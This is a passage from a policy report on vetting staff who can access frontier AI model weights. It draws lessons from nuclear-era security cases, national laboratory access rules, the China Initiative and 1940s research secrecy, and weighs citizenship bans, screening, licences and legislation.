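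It was a poor test of a planned citizenship rule, because a company with six months' notice could check its users and reassign its staff. Employers already know their employees' immigration status, and when they sponsor several common work visas, they must certify whether the job requires an export licence. Advance notice would not replace the excluded staff, so work would probably slow, but a company could continue with fewer people. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* therefore went too far in suggesting that such a policy might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work on them.

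Other companies took the threat seriously. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to a report by The Information cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Officials had earlier suggested banning foreign employees at any American laboratory from using frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Nothing now prevents a similar order against a future model.

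### Foreign scientists at the national laboratories

DOE has long allowed foreign scientists into its 17 national laboratories for unclassified work. It approves each person separately and checks nationals of countries it considers sensitive against counterintelligence records. About 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, according to Senate Intelligence Committee figures quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

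Newer figures cover only Chinese nationals. Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton cited DOE data for fiscal 2025 in a letter published in Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026):

| Type of access | Chinese nationals, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Short visits | about 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | about 1,300 |
| Employment | about 2,100 |

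Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times that year, in person or remotely. The senators describe these people as infiltrating the laboratories, but their letter contains no example of a theft by any of them. The senators also ask DOE whether any of them can see export-controlled technology, and the size of the risk depends largely on the answer.

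Congress has already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The ban exempts permanent residents, and the Secretary of Energy can waive it for individuals. It is part of a defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024, and it took effect in April 2025. Ambrose (2024) described the provision before the vote in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. Biden's officials had objected to an earlier version, arguing that DOE already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024).

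#### The GATE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), known as the GATE Act, would extend a similar ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. It would also end existing access. The Secretary of Energy could make an exception after consulting counterintelligence officials, but would have to certify that the benefits outweigh the risks and give Congress the reasons within 30 days.

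Cotton introduced the bill in March 2025. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August 2026, and later that month AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors for the House version. The Free Beacon expected broad bipartisan support, but Lee's office said Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill.

Neither version is known to have passed either chamber, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so a reintroduced bill would probably be harder to pass. Its sponsors could still try to attach the ban to a defence act, as happened with the weapons laboratories.

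The sponsors mainly argue that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the country's intelligence services. Eleven senators added in January 2026 that China intimidates people abroad, and that vetting therefore cannot make a Chinese citizen safe to admit, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). The concern about pressure is serious, because even an honest scientist with parents in Shanghai may have more to fear from a Chinese official than from an American prosecutor.

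Despite this argument, the bill exempts permanent residents, many of whom are still Chinese citizens with the same legal duty and the same ties to their parents. Deemed-export rules also exempt permanent residents. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is a permanent resident, so he was never legally a foreign person.

### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee's case is the best-known warning against suspecting people because of their origin, though he was not entirely innocent. Lee was born in Taiwan and became an American citizen in 1974. From 1978 he worked at Los Alamos, where he held a Q clearance and wrote code that simulated nuclear explosions.

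In 1995 American intelligence obtained a Chinese document with details of the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead. DOE investigators decided that the leak had probably come from Los Alamos and made Lee their main suspect. They had some grounds for suspecting him. In 1982 he had telephoned a scientist who was under investigation for passing secrets to China, and at first denied to the FBI that he had called. In 1988 Chinese weapons scientists visited his hotel room in Beijing and asked about secret work. He did not report this for about ten years.

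A later Justice Department review found that investigators had settled on Los Alamos and on Lee far too early. Documents with the W-88 information had gone to hundreds of addresses across the government and its contractors. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said Lee's ethnicity was a major reason investigators chose him. Notra Trulock, who had run DOE's intelligence office, denied this.

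While investigating the W-88 case, the FBI discovered a different offence. Between 1993 and 1997, Lee had moved a large collection of weapons code and data from the secure network to an open one, then copied much of it to portable tapes. Many of the files carried only an interim marking, which still required staff to protect them as Restricted Data. At least seven tapes were missing. Lee said he had thrown them away, and the FBI never found them.

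Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee with 59 counts in December 1999, none of which accused him of giving secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge released him and apologised for how the government had treated him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

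In the investigation's defense, it exposed a serious breach that nobody had noticed for years. But the FBI found the breach by examining Lee's computer, and it had nothing to do with where he was born. An automatic block on copying secret files to the open network would have stopped him in 1993, and it would have stopped a US-born colleague too. A citizens-only rule would not have affected Lee, because he was a US citizen. By concentrating on him, the FBI also neglected other possible sources of the W-88 leak, and nobody has ever publicly identified the actual source.

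### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China. One of its clear successes came in 2021, when a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet engine technology from an American company.

Over time, however, prosecutors brought more cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. The Justice Department never published a full list of cases, so reporters at *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in 2021. They found 77 cases and 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Many defendants were in China and could not be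 tried, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean the others were innocent.

Some of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT and an American citizen, in January 2022. A jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme, but he was born in the United States, so screening by national origin would have missed him.

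The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, found that real security concerns, not prejudice, had driven the prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression of bias.

The loss of trust was substantial. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Far fewer will probably leave, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Even so, an AI company has reason to worry when many of the people it wants to hire have considered leaving.

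### Citizens, contacts or licences

An AI company or its regulator could choose between three rules for foreign researchers, or combine them.

| Rule | Whom it would stop | Whom it would miss | Whom it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Foreign agents without American citizenship | Citizens such as Toebbe and Lee | Every foreign citizen, including permanent residents |
| Screening by contacts and conduct | People with undisclosed jobs, funding or official ties abroad | People who hide their ties well or have none | Some loyal people with close family abroad |
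| Licences for named people | Foreign persons whom officials consider risky for a specific job | Citizens and permanent residents | People who cannot wait, and most Chinese nationals where the ITAR apply |

#### Citizens only

A citizenship rule is quick to apply and hard to manipulate. It also avoids a weakness of background checks, since American investigators cannot interview a former neighbour in Beijing or trust a Chinese police record. Senators who support it say that DOE cannot properly vet thousands of applicants anyway.

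The security benefit of excluding researchers by citizenship depends on how likely those excluded are to steal secrets compared with their colleagues, which nobody knows. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people who work on a company's models are Chinese citizens, and that one in a thousand of the other 900 would steal secrets. If Chinese citizens are ten times as likely to do so, the company should expect 1.9 thieves. Excluding all 100 would reduce this to 0.9, but the company would also lose 99 loyal researchers. If Chinese citizens are no more likely than the others to steal secrets, excluding them would reduce the expected number only from 1 to 0.9.

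Court records cannot establish the real ratio, because prosecutors under the China Initiative looked harder at people with links to China and so were bound to find more offences among them. And if a foreign intelligence service's own citizens could no longer get in, it could still offer money to an American, as the Soviet Union often did during the Cold War.

Critics also warn that some excluded researchers would go elsewhere. Khawam and Schnabel note that China actively recruits through a programme called Qiming and also pursues leading researchers who have no ties to the country. If researchers barred from using American training methods in the United States take them to a rival, the rule will have caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

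#### Contacts and conduct

Screening by contacts and conduct uses facts about the individual. It would have given Google a reason to question Linwei Ding once it learned of his work for Chinese start-ups, and Los Alamos a reason to question Lee about the visit to his hotel room. It can also apply to citizens, such as Lieber.

A question about "continuing contact with nationals" of China covers anyone who phones her mother there. If the company treats such contact as a warning sign, it will in effect ban Chinese researchers. It would do better to separate ordinary family contact from paid work, official positions, secret travel and requests for information. The company would then discuss with employees who have family ties what to do if someone pressures them, and promise to help if they report it.

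Supporters of a ban reply that the dangerous ties are the ones China conceals. This is a fair criticism of any questionnaire, and it strengthens the case for government help with vetting.

#### Licences for named people

A licence is the most precise of the three, because officials approve one person for one kind of technology and can attach conditions. It also makes the government share responsibility for the decision. But the burden grows with the number of people covered. If 30% of staff were foreign persons, a company would need 300 licences if the rule applied to all 1,000 people who work on models, but 45 if it applied only to the 150 who can move the weights.

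Delays do the most harm when the government demands licences without warning, as Lutnick did. A company can plan for a wait it knows about, for example by giving a new employee other work, but someone else has to take over if an engineer who is already running a system must stop for two months. Lutnick's order also came with no published criteria, so nobody could tell in advance who would get a licence.

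For most jobs, screening by contacts and conduct is the best of the three rules. Licences make sense for foreign persons who can copy weights or who test models for weapons abilities, because few people are involved and a mistake could do great harm. A citizens-only rule already applies to work that uses the government's own classified information, and it is harder to justify elsewhere. If Congress still wants to exclude nationals of particular countries, it should at least require a public standard, individual waivers with a deadline, and a transition period for people already in their jobs.

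## Giving vetting a legal basis in AI companies

Export law lets the government restrict which foreign employees may work with controlled technology, but not which American citizens may have access that lets them copy a company's model weights. No statute requires an AI company to investigate those citizens. Vetting was easier to require in the nuclear programme because private firms depended on the government for work, secret information and nuclear material.

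### How private firms entered the nuclear system

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly every plant that could make it. Contractors ran the facilities. In the AEC's early years, General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The AEC wrote its security rules into their contracts. A contractor that objected could leave, but the government kept the plant, the material and the secrets.

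A contractor also needs a facility clearance, which is DOE's finding that it can trust the company with secrets or nuclear material at a particular site. A company can get one only if it has a contract or another approved reason. DOE clears the senior managers, approves a security plan and examines who owns the company. If a foreign owner has too much influence, DOE can require the company to put cleared American citizens in charge of the secret work. An AI scheme that vetted only employees would miss the risk from foreign owners, because a large investor might get sensitive information by asking the company for it, without needing a spy on the staff.

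#### Access permits

In the mid-1950s many companies wanted to build civil reactors without working for the AEC, so the AEC created access permits for them. The system survives in Part 725 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. A company, a university or a self-employed consultant can apply to see Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy. The permits don't cover weapons data or anything Top Secret. An applicant generally has to show only a possible use in its business to see Confidential data, but must show a need and describe the project to see Secret data.

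Foreign companies and individuals who are not American citizens cannot apply. A corporation must list its directors' citizenship and say whether any foreigner controls it. Employees who need the data for their jobs cannot apply themselves, so their employer must.

Even when a company has a permit, everyone who will see the data needs a personal clearance, and the company pays DOE's charges for it. DOE also reviews the company's plan for protecting the information. The permit normally lasts two years. DOE can revoke it for a false statement or a broken rule, or because it finds that revocation is in the public interest.

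Permits for uranium enrichment data carry much heavier conditions. Most applicants for the detailed data pay $25,000. A company with a permit must report its results to DOE every quarter and let officials inspect its experimental equipment. It must also license related inventions to the government at reasonable royalties and, if DOE asks, to other companies, including foreign ones. AI companies would probably resist such terms, since their training methods are what they most want to keep from competitors.

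Part 725 nearly acquired an expiry date in July 2026 under the Department of Energy's rule on automatic expiry, which the department withdrew four days before it was due to take effect. Most regulations covered by the rule would have lapsed after one year, but the department gave Part 725 five years because it governs access to classified information. In mid-July the official online code marked Part 725 as recently changed, but the text of 15 July contains no expiry date. The matching proposal would add one if adopted.

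#### Why the companies complied

Each of these arrangements offered a company something it could not get elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build power reactors, but they needed a government licence, and the government owned the enriched uranium in the reactors until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. A company that rejected the security rules would have had no fuel for its reactor.

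An AI company owns its models, buys or rents its chips from other companies, and sells mostly to private customers, so the government has much less to withhold. It can offer contracts, warnings about foreign spies and background checks that private employers cannot make. It could also offer secure computing sites, which officials must plan under a presidential memorandum of June 2026. A company that trained a model at a government site would have to accept the government's rules on who could enter. This arrangement would be the closest AI equivalent to leasing uranium, but companies with their own data centres could decline it.

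### Four routes for AI companies

The government could leave vetting to the companies, help those that ask, require its suppliers to do it, or make it compulsory by law. The table shows how each arrangement would probably work.

| | Company alone | Voluntary government help | Government contract | Statute or licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Employment contract and consent | Partnership agreement and consent | Purchasing rules | Act of Congress |
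| Who investigates | Company or screening firm | Company, with government checks | Company or government, as the contract provides | Government, or company under government rules |
| Who decides | Company | Company, on government advice | Company, or government where the job needs a clearance | Government agency, or company under its rules |
| Who pays | Company | Open question | Company, which may add the cost to its price | Company, as under Part 725, or taxpayers |
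| If a person fails | No job, or different work | No job, or different work, perhaps for secret reasons | No work on the contract | No protected work at any covered company |
| If a company refuses to take part | No penalty | No penalty | Loss of the contract | Fine or loss of the licence |

#### Company screening alone

Companies have screened staff for years. By June 2024, Google and OpenAI had tightened their checks on employees and applicants, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Investors such as Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies they fund to do the same. The report also noted concern that the checks would increase xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry.

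A company can begin vetting at once and knows its own jobs better than any agency does. But it also decides how much security to have while competitors are moving fast. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some OpenAI staff raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

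The company also decides alone whether someone has broken its rules. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The three published a letter giving their own account. The dismissals may have been justified, but no rule required OpenAI to let an independent person examine the evidence first, as DOE must when someone contests the loss of a clearance.

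#### Help for willing companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11, gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing information about threats, testing defences together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

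Those four words are all the memorandum contains on the subject. It leaves open which employees the government would check, which records it would search, who would pay and whether an employee could challenge the result. It creates no rights enforceable in court. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's main policies, but those policies do not mention vetting staff. A company can therefore turn down the help without breaking any rule.

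The deadline passed on 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce their partnerships, so they could be checking some companies' staff without the public knowing. That secrecy may help counterintelligence, but employees should at least know that their employer shares their names with the government and what happens if a check raises doubts about them.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep sensitive findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect informants and other secret sources. But the company would be relying on a judgment without knowing the doubts behind it, as General Groves did in 1943 when he accepted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs. The government could reduce this problem by also stating how confident it is and suggesting a precaution, such as keeping the person away from the model weights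 for six months.

#### Conditions in government contracts

Congress has already moved in this direction with section 1513 of the defence bill for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section, described in Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), requires the Defense Department to develop security standards for AI that cover insider threats, among other risks.

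A newer bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, focuses on the companies themselves. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. It would apply to companies that have or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

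These contractors would have to tell the department how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft. They would also have to report who has access to the weights, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would confirm the information at least every 90 days and report acute national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours.

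The bill would not require companies to vet anyone. Its guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary, so a company could truthfully report a weak policy and still comply. But the reports would show officials for the first time how vetting differs between companies, and the department could then write minimum standards into later contracts.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors could try to add it to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December. It also describes a push to amend the defence bill, but that push concerned exports of AI chips to China.

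A more basic limit of contracts is that a company can do without them. In May 2026 the department made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic still released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the next month, and the Commerce Department soon considered them dangerous enough to restrict.

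The existing contracts may also protect less than they seem to. An engineer who works with a model on a classified military network needs a clearance because the network holds government secrets, but a colleague who looks after the same model's weights at company headquarters may not need one. A vetting condition would have to cover that colleague too.

#### A statute or licence

Only an Act of Congress could require vetting at companies that refuse both government help and government contracts. The best nuclear model for such an Act may be the rules for ordinary power stations, where most workers never see Restricted Data and hold no clearance. Since 1986 the Atomic Energy Act has required reactor operators to fingerprint people who can enter sensitive areas without an escort. The FBI checks the fingerprints against its criminal records, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends the results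 to the operator, and the operator pays for the check.

The commission's rules add checks on identity, past jobs, credit and references, and a psychological assessment. The operator then decides whether to admit the person. It must give anyone it refuses the reason, let them add information, and have the decision reviewed by someone who took no part in it. Operators also share records of refusals, so a mistaken refusal at one plant can count against a worker at another.

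This system shows that Congress can require vetting at private companies without classifying their information. An AI law could likewise require vetting for people who can copy the weights of models above a stated threshold. It would avoid most of the free speech problems that a new category of classified information would raise, because it would regulate access to a company's files without restricting publication.

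Such a law would also have to specify what happens to people who fail vetting. Under *Greene v. McElroy*, in which an engineer had lost his clearance because of statements by unnamed accusers, a programme that relied on secret evidence would need clear authority from Congress or the President. Congress should provide an appeal in the same law, since courts rarely question the merits of a clearance decision.

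No such law appears close. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to recommend, by 1 February 2027, how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes incident reporting as a central priority for the force. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that after its first meeting the force had committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, but none specifically on vetting. The force's head, Jay Clayton, has called espionage against AI companies a reality. He also sets clearance policy as Director of National Intelligence, so he is well placed to propose a vetting scheme.

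Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans in Congress both support compulsory safety rules for the most advanced models, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting. Lau and colleagues describe plans to expand incident reporting and to require audits of AI systems that help build new models. A vetting requirement would fit more easily into such a law than into a separate nuclear-style statute.

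### Employment law

Until Congress acts, a company that wants to investigate its staff must follow ordinary employment law. Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, whose Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is stricter than the laws of most states. The act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. Khawam and Schnabel explain that the employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

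Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He said candidates should not receive counterintelligence assessments of themselves. A foreign agent who received one would learn what the investigators knew and perhaps how they had found out.

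The conflict is mainly over the copy of the report. Notice and permission do little harm, because applicants for a Q clearance also know about the investigation and sign a form allowing it. Khawam and Schnabel therefore propose that Congress override only the state procedures that obstruct vetting, only for defined sensitive AI jobs, and leave the other protections in place.

Overriding California's law would not be enough, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting the applicant because of it. The Act exempts federal agencies in some national security investigations, but not private companies. Congress would have to amend the Act too, or let the government do the sensitive part of the check.

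Workers have good reasons to object to an override. A screening firm can confuse two people with the same name or misunderstand a business tie, and workers often discover the mistake by reading their copy of the report. A DOE employee whose clearance is in doubt receives a letter explaining why and can ask for a hearing. An override that provided neither a letter nor a hearing would give an AI engineer less protection than a nuclear warhead designer has. A company might also call many jobs sensitive to quietly investigate employees who had complained about safety.

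Supporters can answer that a person with access to model weights may do damage that no lawsuit can repair, and that the response to a national threat should not depend on one state's procedures. Those arguments justify withholding some of a report, but not all of it. A better rule would let a company withhold only the passages that a federal official certifies as sensitive. The person being vetted would get a summary of those passages and could ask an independent reviewer with a clearance to read the original. DOE already handles secret evidence in much the same way.

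#### When a government rule makes a refusal lawful

The legal basis of a vetting scheme can determine whether a company may refuse someone. Federal immigration law forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, except when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A company that adopted a citizens-only rule on its own could therefore break the law, even though the same rule would be legal if a defence contract required it.

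The federal ban on discrimination by national origin has a similar exception for security requirements under a statute or executive order. Similarly, a 1988 law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, but the government can test some contractors' employees in national defence work.

California's law also stops screening firms from reporting most criminal convictions more than seven years old, unless a government regulator requires the employer to look for them. A federal vetting rule could therefore remove that limit without overriding state law. These exceptions give security managers a reason to want regulation. They also give Congress a reason to write the criteria carefully, because a vague security requirement could excuse otherwise illegal discrimination.

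### Oversight and the cost to small firms

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care businesses. It finds that a regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, ways to check compliance, and penalties. Regimes that are weak in any of these have more security gaps.

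In the nuclear system, DOE has its own specialists, the Atomic Energy Act sets the basic vetting requirement, inspectors visit sites, and a company can lose its facility clearance. Memorandum 11 provides expertise but no requirements, inspections or penalties for companies that decline to vet staff. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would add reporting but no minimum standard to check the reports against.

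RAND's researchers then rated four ways of organising AI security. The ratings cover security as a whole, not just vetting, and are based on judgement rather than measured results.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval required for sales to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
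| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be justified if AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter rules if the risk is smaller. They do not name a single best option, but they recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity, which would matter most to small firms.

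Vetting would be harder for a small company than for a large one. For a rough estimate, suppose a start-up has 30 employees, 20 of whom work with the weights. With the same prices, waiting time and staff costs as in the earlier example of a company with 3,000 staff, Tier 5 investigations of all 20 would cost $117,800, and the wait would cost about $3.3 million in lost work. The larger company can give people other tasks for eight months, but the start-up would have almost nobody left to build its product. It would also need a security officer and an approved site, which cost only slightly less for a small company than for a large one.

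Congress could let existing staff keep working under extra supervision while they wait to be vetted, and pay for background investigations of small companies' staff. It could also exempt companies below a threshold, as the Banks and Gillibrand bill does for firms without large defence contracts. An exemption based on a company's spending is reasonable as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train. But if Steven Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could be enough to train such a model, the rule would exempt the small groups most likely to discover how to do it.

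## Applying vetting to universities and independent researchers

A law that made AI companies vet their staff would not cover people who work alone or most university research, which is published for anyone to read. Early nuclear research raised the same difficulty. The physicists who first tried to keep fission secret in 1939 mostly worked at universities, and their main organiser, Leo Szilard, had no job.

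### How physicists withheld the fission papers

In March 1939 physicists at Columbia University found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the result secret. Enrico Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs their plan from letters and interviews. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. The Americans also brought in John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

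Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Smyth's official US government account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. According to Weart, Joliot also refused because he believed in open science, needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep a pact proposed by two little-known refugees. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

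The committee that began reviewing fission papers in June 1940 succeeded where this plan had failed. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin led the committee and persuaded journal editors to cooperate. By then France was falling to Germany, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

Even willing scientists could withhold only work they recognised as dangerous. That same month Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Louis Turner of Princeton also had not realised that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb, but he sent a copy to Szilard, who persuaded him to delay it.

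Young scientists lost the most from secrecy. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, withheld his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Szilard told a government committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves deserved compensation for withholding their work, perhaps from a special fund. The committee did not act on this.

Withholding papers also gave outsiders a clue that secret work was under way. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

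Publishing the withheld plutonium papers after the war also took effort. Tate wanted to print them, and their authors agreed. Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos over its security rules, thought further delay would harm research. But he advised Tate to check every possible way first because of what he called "spy scare hysteria" (APS News, 2024).

### Secret work away from the campus

Once the government took over nuclear research, universities kept most secret work separate from their students. The University of California managed Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and, from 1952, a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, about 40 miles from its Berkeley campus. Staff at both laboratories needed clearances, but Berkeley students did not, and the physics department could admit foreigners and publish freely.

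Student protests during the Vietnam War widened the separation. Stanford cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up a laboratory that designed missile guidance systems in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research on an air force base outside Boston.

A university could likewise keep a company's unreleased AI model in a separate building with vetted staff. Doctoral students should not base a thesis on work there, because they might be unable to publish it. But a separate building protects only secrets that someone has already identified, and a student might make a dangerous discovery in an ordinary office.

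### The 1949 dispute over AEC fellowships

In 1949 Congress considered investigating students who had no access to secrets. The AEC was funding hundreds of graduate science students, and the National Research Council chose them on merit. Applicants faced a loyalty check only if their work involved Restricted Data, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position*.

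On 12 May a congressman revealed that one fellow, Hans Freistadt of the University of North Carolina, was a Communist. TIME reported that Freistadt was receiving $1,600 to study general relativity. When a member of Congress asked the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, whether he would keep a Communist in school at public expense, Lilienthal said he would.

He soon had to give way, and the AEC began to require every fellow to take a loyalty oath and swear that he or she was not a Communist. Freistadt lost both the fellowship and his part-time teaching job. The university's trustees later imposed a loyalty oath on employees, according to UNC's *Hans Freistadt*.

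Senator Joseph O'Mahoney then proposed FBI investigations of all fellows. His proposal would have let the Attorney General bar anyone he had reasonable grounds to think disloyal, without telling the student of the charges or holding a hearing. The Federation of American Scientists (1949) reported in its newsletter that some of the senators who supported him thought the government had a duty not to educate disloyal people, and that others expected the fellows to move into secret work eventually and thought it would save money to investigate them before paying for their training.

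Oppenheimer (1949), in *A Letter to Senator McMahon*, wrote that at most 15% of scientists even in the most relevant fields would work on atomic programmes. He pointed out that Joliot, a Communist, had helped discover artificial radioactivity, on which nearly all the peaceful uses of atomic energy then depended. He also doubted that investigating someone at twenty could show whether they would be loyal at thirty. Szilard, in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised colleagues who had accepted a sworn statement in the hope of avoiding FBI checks. He argued that if the statement was reasonable, so was checking whether it was true.

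The argument led where Szilard had predicted. Congress passed O'Mahoney's measure that August, and by March 1950 the Federation of American Scientists was opposing an FBI check for staff and fellows of the planned National Science Foundation (NSF).

Oppenheimer's case against investigating students still applies to most AI students, who have no secrets to give away. It is weaker for a student who might invent a dangerous method, because her own research could do harm, while a thesis on general relativity could not help anyone build a bomb. Even then, a loyalty investigation would not reveal what she was about to discover.

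### Directive 189 and fundamental research

The main rule protecting open university research is National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. Officials had worried in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike a company's private research or product development.

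The directive says that if national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. Officials should consider whether classification is needed before they award a grant. They may not put the research in a vague intermediate category and tell professors to handle it carefully. Congress can still impose other restrictions by law.

Export law contains a similar exclusion. Technology that arises from fundamental research is outside the Export Administration Regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The exclusion covers the results of the research but not necessarily the technology used to produce them. If a company lends a university controlled technology in confidence, showing it to a foreign student can still be a deemed export.

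The Bush administration reaffirmed Directive 189 in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and it was still official policy in 2025. A president could replace it without asking Congress.

### What Memorandum 33 makes researchers disclose

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump signed in January 2021, covers researchers' outside ties rather than their results. It directs agencies to make applicants for research funding disclose their other funding, jobs and foreign appointments, including any participation in a foreign government's recruitment programme. The aim is to reveal conflicts of interest, such as a professor's promise to do the same work for a university in China.

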